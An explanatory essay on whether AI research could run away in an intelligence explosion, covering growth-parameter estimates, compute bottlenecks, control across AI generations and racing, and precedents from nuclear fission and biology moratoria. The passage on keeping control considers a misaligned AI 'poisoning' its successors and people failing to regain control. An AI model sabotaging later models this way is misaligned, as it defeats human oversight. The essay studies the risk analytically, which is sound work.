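Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Growth would begin at the pace set by human researchers, speed up as AI shortened each generation, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion. But Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

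### Estimates of r

The parameter r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), an early and detailed attempt by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, gives a figure below 1 for computer chess. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4, based on how quickly software in several fields doubled in efficiency. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a proxy for the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects the earlier ones.

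| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

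The studies define their ranges differently, but most of the ranges include 1. Even a single study can give readers different impressions. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, uses a value of about 1.25, a rough average of the 2024 study's figures for several kinds of software, although the figure for chess is 0.83. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, draws on the same study and concludes that a runaway is plausible but the evidence is inconclusive.

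Tadepalli estimates the quantity that matters most directly: how much work a developer gets from the compute that runs its AI researchers. This efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which puts r just over 1. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The main one tracks how cheaply open models could reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, but covers few models over a short period. Better knowledge of the efficiency growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs, more than all the model's other inputs together.

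The estimates of r could be too low or too high. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that Transformers took from computer vision. If research in those fields grew more slowly, the true r is higher than the estimates. But compute grew very quickly over the same years, and some improvements, including the Transformer, help much more when compute is plentiful. Chan and colleagues note that studies may have credited software with gains that depended on extra compute, which would make their estimates of r too high.

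Ho and Whitfill's figures, averaged across three fields, give a c of 1.40 and a b of 1.01. Chan and colleagues use these values to calculate that fully automated research would reach ten times its starting pace in about 17 months. But a c of 1.40 looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make the gain smaller than twofold. Ord and Tadepalli both cap c at 1. Setting c to 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months only to about 23.

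A deeper problem is that Jones designed the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research effort by thousands. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The model also assumes that more researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than one of the field's leading figures.

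These models can identify the conditions for a runaway, but neither they nor a precise measurement of r today can establish that those conditions hold. Ord shows that because r can change as software improves, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a finite stretch of the curve without assuming a shape for the whole curve. An r of 1.3 this year would be a reason to worry, but it could fall below 1 after two more doublings, and an r of 0.9 could rise.

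### Whether scarce compute breaks the loop

The basic equation includes only labour. AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and a company can't copy its chips the way it copies software. If nothing can substitute for experiments, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. How the companies responded should show how easily they could swap labour and compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute, and if it is zero, extra labour can't help at all.

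When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58, so the loop could keep running. They then counted how many experiments close to the size of a leading model each company could afford. Leading models had grown so much that these experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. By this measure the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the loop would stall.

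Neither answer deserves much confidence, because both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need experiments near full size. Chan and colleagues suggest that better researchers could learn more from small experiments, and that more efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. The second suggestion is weaker if experiments have to grow with the leading models, because the same software gains make those models larger in effect. The number of full-scale experiments a company can run then stays the same.

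In a middle case, labour and compute can partly replace each other. Ho and Whitfill guess that leading companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If compute contributes to research in that proportion and its supply stays fixed, all their estimates of r fall by a factor of three. The estimate for language models would then drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of the estimates would support a runaway.

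A bottleneck can prevent a runaway and still allow very fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where labour and compute are moderately poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30 times, enough to fit a year's progress into 12 days. If labour and compute count equally and the elasticity is 0.5, the same formula allows only a doubling of speed. No one has a good estimate of the elasticity.

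Compute also affects how to interpret a past speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Growth in training compute accounts for part of any progress, so software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. The exact size of the labour speed-up depends on this assumption of equal importance.

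All these calculations hold compute fixed, but companies are buying more of it every year. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which AI speeds up research on chips as well as software. Automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion, even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

### Amdahl's law and the work left to people

Amdahl's law also covers work that AI speeds up without making it instantaneous. If AI does a share p of a project s times faster, the whole project goes faster by:

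1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 95% of the work ten times faster, the project goes 6.9 times faster. Even if AI did that 95% perfectly and instantly, the other 5% would still take as long as before, so the project could go at most 20 times faster.

This limit rises steeply as the human share approaches zero. It is 2 when AI does half the work, 50 when it does 98% and 100 when it does 99%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the limit, just as automating the first half does. This supports the incremental argument, since steps that look the same size can have very different effects, and the largest effects come last. Even the 20-fold limit would allow a decade's research in six months.

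Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work is needed in fixed proportion to everything else. Tadepalli relaxes this assumption with a parameter, σ, that measures how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. If p is the share of work automated, the limit on the speedup becomes 1/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Automating 95% of the work then gives a limit of 20 when σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, and roughly 2,200 when σ is 0.61, the value that *GATE* uses. A real company would fall well short of the higher limit, which assumes unlimited compute, but the difference shows how much the result depends on whether researchers can work around the tasks that AI can't do.

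For progress to keep accelerating, AI must also keep taking over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates how quickly this happens from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people. On this evidence, automation is advancing about three times as fast as needed for a runaway, although the range of estimates again includes rates that are too slow. Both of Tadepalli's conditions, fast enough automation and an r above 1, hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion.

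The estimate assumes that an AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. But some short tasks, such as judging whether a surprising result is worth another month's work, may take much longer to automate than their length suggests.

### Keeping control from one generation to the next

Fast progress is dangerous mainly if people lose control of AI along the way. If they keep control of each new generation with probability q, and can't regain it once they lose it, the chance that they still have control after n generations is q^n. If q is 0.99, each generation carries a 1% risk of losing control, which a company might well accept, but the chance of still having control after 50 generations is about 61%. For that chance to be 95%, q would have to be about 0.999.

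The calculation summarizes the incremental argument, but it assumes that the generations are independent and equally risky. They probably aren't independent, because developers reuse their methods. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a company's method of controlling AI works for every generation, and a 1% chance that it fails at the first. The first generation is then as risky as in the original calculation, but the chance of keeping control through all 50 is 99%.

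The risk could also change with time. If it starts at 1% and rises by a twentieth of its value each generation, because more capable systems are harder to oversee, the chance of keeping control for 50 generations is about 12%. If it instead falls by a twentieth each generation, because developers learn from experience, the chance is about 83%, and it stays above 80% however many generations follow. Losing control eventually is therefore almost certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough.

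The assumption that people can't regain control is also questionable, since they might notice a problem and go back to an older model. But Chan and colleagues argue that a misaligned AI working on its successors could "poison" them, and Ord likewise worries that a single unaligned system could corrupt all later ones. An older model would help only if people found the fault in time and knew which generation was the last sound one.

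Fifty steps that each carry a 1% risk of losing control leave a 61% chance of keeping it, and five steps at 10% each leave a 59% chance. The calculation therefore doesn't show that many small steps are worse than a few large ones.

### Racing and safety

The risk at each step depends partly on how careful developers are, and competition can make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this effect. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the AI causes no disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

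A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If e is 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to the follower, which will cut its safety to zero if it must to win. To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the follower would rather let a fairly careful leader win than win recklessly. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. In this version of the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

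Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities can also increase it. Two teams have the strongest reason to cut back on safety when they know they are almost equally capable, while a team that doesn't know how it compares may be more careful.

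Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar problem between states but don't model it formally. A state that loses control of its AI in a race endangers all the others, but so does one that succeeds and keeps control, because its rivals may fear for their survival. In the 2013 model, that fear corresponds to a value of e close to 1.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety always slows a developer down. Actual developers compete repeatedly, and some of their customers will pay for reliability. OpenAI could delay a model in August 2026 without dropping out of the race. The model fits best when developers believe that the next system will decide everything, and changes in e then matter a great deal. A lead of 0.05 allows almost no safety between bitter enemies, but it would allow full safety if the rivals agreed to share the gains so evenly that e fell to 0.05.

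## Nuclear fission: small steps, a sharp threshold and a failed attempt at secrecy

Campaigners for limits on AI research cite nuclear fission more than any other historical case. Physicists went from discovering the neutron to building a bomb in thirteen years, and much of the research in between looked like ordinary science. They also faced a real threshold, and some tried to hold back the research before anyone reached it.

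### From the neutron to the bomb

James Chadwick discovered the neutron in Cambridge in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them, and physicists began firing them at one element after another. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more nuclei, and so on. Szilard didn't know which element would behave this way.

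In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons could produce much lighter elements, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. In March 1939 groups in Paris and New York showed that each split, or fission, releases about two or three neutrons. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler worked out that uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, is the isotope that splits easily.

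All of this appeared in journals that anyone could read. In an interview on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* page, Lew Kowarski of the Paris group called its relationship with the New York physicists "a kind of collaboration by publication". Even Szilard, who feared a bomb more than any of them, co-wrote *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939), a paper on chain reactions published a month before the war.

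No single discovery showed how to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, lists nine important ones. Scientists published five and kept four secret: that a reactor could work, that carbon could slow its neutrons, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that people could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

Those nine small research steps made a bomb possible, but governments still had to decide to build one, and building it took an enormous amount of work. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people before the first test in July 1945.

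### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons become 900, then 810, and after 50 generations about five remain. If k is 1.1, a thousand neutrons become about 117,000 after 50 generations. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady level.

k falls when neutrons escape through the surface or other materials absorb them. A larger pile of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each added layer raises k a little. The chain reaction cannot keep growing until k passes 1.

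Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 under the stands of a university sports ground in autumn 1942. It consisted of graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. Graphite, a form of carbon, slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that the US government released in 1952, describes how the team worked out where the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction lay before reaching it.

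Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading rose from 42 counts a minute at the 15th layer to 470 at the 36th and 12,400 at the 54th. It isn't obvious from these counts alone where the reaction would run away, but Fermi knew from theory that the square of the pile's effective radius, divided by the count, would reach zero at the layer where k reached 1. That figure fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 149 at the 36th and 9.5 at the 54th. The curve pointed to zero at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th.

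During construction they kept strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in the pile, any one of which was enough to hold k below 1. On 2 December they drew out the last control rod in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. According to Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch*, Fermi announced just after the final pull that the count would now keep climbing, and it did. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every minute until the safety rods stopped it at about half a watt.

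### Why the reaction grew slowly

More than 99% of the neutrons from a fission come out almost instantly. Physicists call these prompt neutrons. The remaining 0.65% or so come from the fragments of the split nucleus, seconds or even a minute later. (The measurement available in 1942, which Smyth reproduces in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb, put this share at 1.0%, give or take 0.2.)

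A prompt neutron in a graphite pile takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause another fission. But 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, by an average of about 18 seconds based on the delay times in Smyth's history. They raise the average generation time to about 0.12 seconds, roughly a hundred times longer. At a k of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, or a little over two minutes by this rough method. Fermi reported a doubling time of one minute, but the estimate still explains why people had time to react. If every neutron had been prompt, the doubling time would have been just over a second.

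Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. Once k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65%, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone. The same figures give these approximate doubling times:

| k | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 2 minutes |
| 1.003 | 10 seconds |
| 1.0065 | just under 1 second |
| 1.01 | a fifth of a second |

At a k of 1.01, a pile starting from half a watt would in theory have reached 500 megawatts in about six seconds. In practice it would have burned or broken apart first, spreading radioactive material over part of Chicago. It would not have exploded like an atomic bomb, which uses nearly pure fissile material and has neutron generations of about ten billionths of a second.

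### What the physicists could calculate

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, points out how few precautions the team took. They built the reactor in a large city because work on a site outside it had fallen behind, and they had no containment building. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the team avoided disaster because Fermi understood delayed neutrons and knew how far he could take the reaction. They conclude that AI developers, who understand their systems far less well, should not take comparable risks.

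Fermi's understanding was less complete than this suggests. Smyth records that the pile reached the threshold at three quarters of the height predicted by the most cautious estimates, because earlier experiments had underestimated k. A team that trusted those estimates and built to the planned size without checking would have gone well past the threshold. The physicists were protected mainly because they knew from theory what to measure every day.

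They also used calculation to rule out a much worse disaster. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it could not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later explained in a report that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. This too was a question about a threshold, and the physicists answered it before the first test.

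Such calculations can miss an important reaction. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 was about three times as powerful as its designers expected, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The atmosphere calculation had a wider margin for error, but it too relied on people having thought of every reaction that mattered.

No calculation of this quality exists for AI, but *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a counterpart to k. It is the gain in research productivity from better AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that reaches the next model and divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. The measure resembles the economists' r, but Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement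 feeds back into research.

That delay acts rather like delayed neutrons. If Burtsev's number is 1.2 and each development cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much money and labour a company adds. If the cycle shrinks to one month, the minimum doubling time falls to less than four months.

In Burtsev's model, laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. If two laboratories each have a value of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's advances, together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold. A regulator who examined each laboratory separately would miss this, much as someone who tested single bricks would learn little about the pile.

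But Burtsev chose the main values for illustration, because nobody has measured them directly. Fermi had an equation and a new measurement to put into it each night, whereas AI researchers have several candidate equations and no agreed measurement. The quantities in those equations may also change with each new model, unlike the properties of uranium.

### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In a letter that Weart quotes, he predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was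 true of the reactions he then had in mind.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi to keep further work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a chain reaction and called this remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means people may die. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

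The only other group doing similar experiments was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. Szilard wrote to him in February that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi wanted to publish too, but he agreed to a delay when Szilard and Teller outvoted him.

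On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, Bohr went along despite his doubts, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined in, leaving the French as the only group that had not agreed.

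Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and thought industrial power was a nearer prospect than a bomb. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University, so he doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, his group could lose credit and funding. He also doubted that the manuscripts would be kept from the Germans. Finally, an American press report wrongly suggested that a group in Washington had already announced the main result. That group had seen only delayed neutrons, which later made Chicago Pile-1 controllable.

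In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the paper may have encouraged Soviet research as well.

### The secrecy of 1940

After war began in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans kept publishing. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a graphite reactor could work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but later agreed at the request of George Pegram, the head of his department. Louis Turner of Princeton had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb in a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new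 element capable of fission, now called plutonium. In May Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

In June two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They hadn't connected their discovery with fission. Other scientists protested, and a committee under Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for journal editors to send it every paper on fission. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would keep their credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

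The secrecy probably helped. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. However, the German project also lacked money and political priority, so with the right figure it might have built a reactor but not a bomb. The secrecy also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

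### The plans for international control

After the war, governments tried to agree on limits. In March 1946 the United States published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led its panel of advisers. The panel thought inspectors could never reliably police national nuclear industries, because plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could do safer work under licence. Inspectors could then enforce a simple rule, since any national plant for enriching uranium would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

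The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and then agree on controls. It also refused to give up its veto.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have preserved the US monopoly while foreign inspectors examined Soviet industry, and the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check for secret bombs. Trust was low in any case. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union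 and Poland abstained, and the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research face some of the same obstacles.

Later agreements had narrower aims and achieved more. The 1963 test ban ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, but left out underground tests because the parties couldn't agree on inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea left it, and all four now have the bomb. Rivals also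 cooperated without a treaty. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

These treaties limit tests, weapons and materials but don't forbid research on fission, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful nuclear research. They are therefore better precedents for controlling the chips that AI needs than for banning a line of AI research. Even the comparison with chips is imperfect, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. Bomb designers also learned to use less material, but physics limited how little they could use.

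### How well the comparison holds

The sharp threshold at k = 1, the best-known part of this history, is weak evidence about AI because it comes from a particular physical law, and nobody has shown that AI research follows a similar one. Fermi's team also crossed the threshold on purpose and kept control of the reaction.

The research itself supports the incremental argument better. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot-Curie all doubted that a bomb was near, because they imagined one made from tons of natural uranium. They were right about that design, but they hadn't seriously considered separating uranium-235, and they didn't know about plutonium. McMillan and Abelson published a vital step towards the bomb without realising it. Even leading experts, working with well-understood physics, could not tell which of their small steps mattered most.

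The case for research restraint is more mixed. The 1939 plan failed even though it needed only a few laboratories to cooperate. The 1940 plan succeeded when France was collapsing and American physicists felt almost at war. The wartime fear that made them keep secrets from an enemy also made them build the bomb as fast as they could. A worldwide limit on AI research would need rivals to hold back together, which neither plan attempted. The scarcity of uranium and the huge plants needed to process it gave governments a second chance at control after the knowledge had spread.

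Choosing one dramatic technology can also make sudden jumps look more common than they are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for other cases. In 37 technological trends, it found ten events that clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, and five that brought between ten and a hundred years' worth (Grace, 2020). These figures don't show how likely a jump is in an average technology, because the group was looking for jumps. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reports that the group offered people $50 to $500 for good examples.

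Nuclear weapons are one of the largest jumps AI Impacts found. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that they increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as 7,000 years of earlier progress. But early bombs gave no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. One reply to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that cost is the wrong measure, because the bomb mattered for being possible at all, with about a million times the energy density of chemical explosives. That is persuasive for war, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city. But an observer in 1945 who tracked only cost would have seen no clear jump, and AI researchers don't yet agree on which measure would reveal one in AI.

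## Biology: what happened when scientists held back particular experiments

Biologists have held back experiments in peacetime several times since 1974, whereas the physicists of 1940 kept their work secret because of a war. The biology cases are closer to what campaigners want for AI, because biologists usually stopped one particular kind of experiment and let the rest of the field carry on.

### Recombinant DNA

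In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from bacteria. The next step would have been to put the combined molecule into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in human intestines. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory warned that this might expose laboratory workers to tumour genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

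Berg's decision to stop delayed only his own group. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Biologists who heard about such experiments at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy turned to Berg for help.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked for the pause to last until scientists had either assessed the hazards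 or found ways to stop the molecules spreading, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter. Some scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes compliance as universal.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. It replaced the seven-month pause with graded safety precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they passed through airlocks and showered on the way out. The plan relied even more on biological barriers, which were bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments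 stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Three prominent scientists, including Cohen, voted against the final document.

Graded containment partly answers the third premise of the incremental argument, that nobody can say which step crosses the line. The biologists couldn't say either, but they matched the containment to their best guess of the risk, started with strict rules and planned to adjust them as they learned. This works if the containment holds even when the guess is wrong.

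The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the plan into detailed guidelines in July 1976. One category of experiment required *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered sixteen bills on the subject and passed none, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

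The best-known breach came after the pause, when the commercial value of the technique was obvious. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which a new company, Genentech, hoped to manufacture. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat gene using a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the director hadn't yet certified. Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a carrier that was certified but less safe. The laboratory's leaders announced their success in May without mentioning any of this. The speed of the work made other scientists suspicious. A group at Harvard was taking considerably longer over similar experiments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977).

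Nobody was harmed, and within a few years most scientists thought the dangers were small. NIH relaxed the rules, and *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards. The 1974 pause therefore shows that scientists can stop together briefly and start again under rules, but not that stopping prevents disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent.

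### Making viruses more transmissible

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the viruses might escape or that somebody might copy the methods.

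In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers declared that governments had had time to write rules and that work could resume in countries that had done so. No one is known to have broken the pause. It held back new experiments, but journals published both of the original papers while it was in force, so the existing methods did not stay secret.

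The next pause came from the US government. In 2014 staff at a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped funding new experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing funding to pause voluntarily, and NIH later let some projects continue. The funding pause lasted 38 months, until case-by-case review replaced it in December 2017.

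It was difficult to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH ruled that it didn't cover work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded under a grant to the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. But NIH required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. The viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic, but the dispute shows how hard it is to restrict experiments by their outcome, which researchers don't know in advance.

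Current US policy relies even more on outcomes. President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research in May 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed in July 2026. It replaces the earlier lists of pathogens with seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. The government won't fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent board reviews less clear cases. Researchers must declare whether their work falls under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Violators can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

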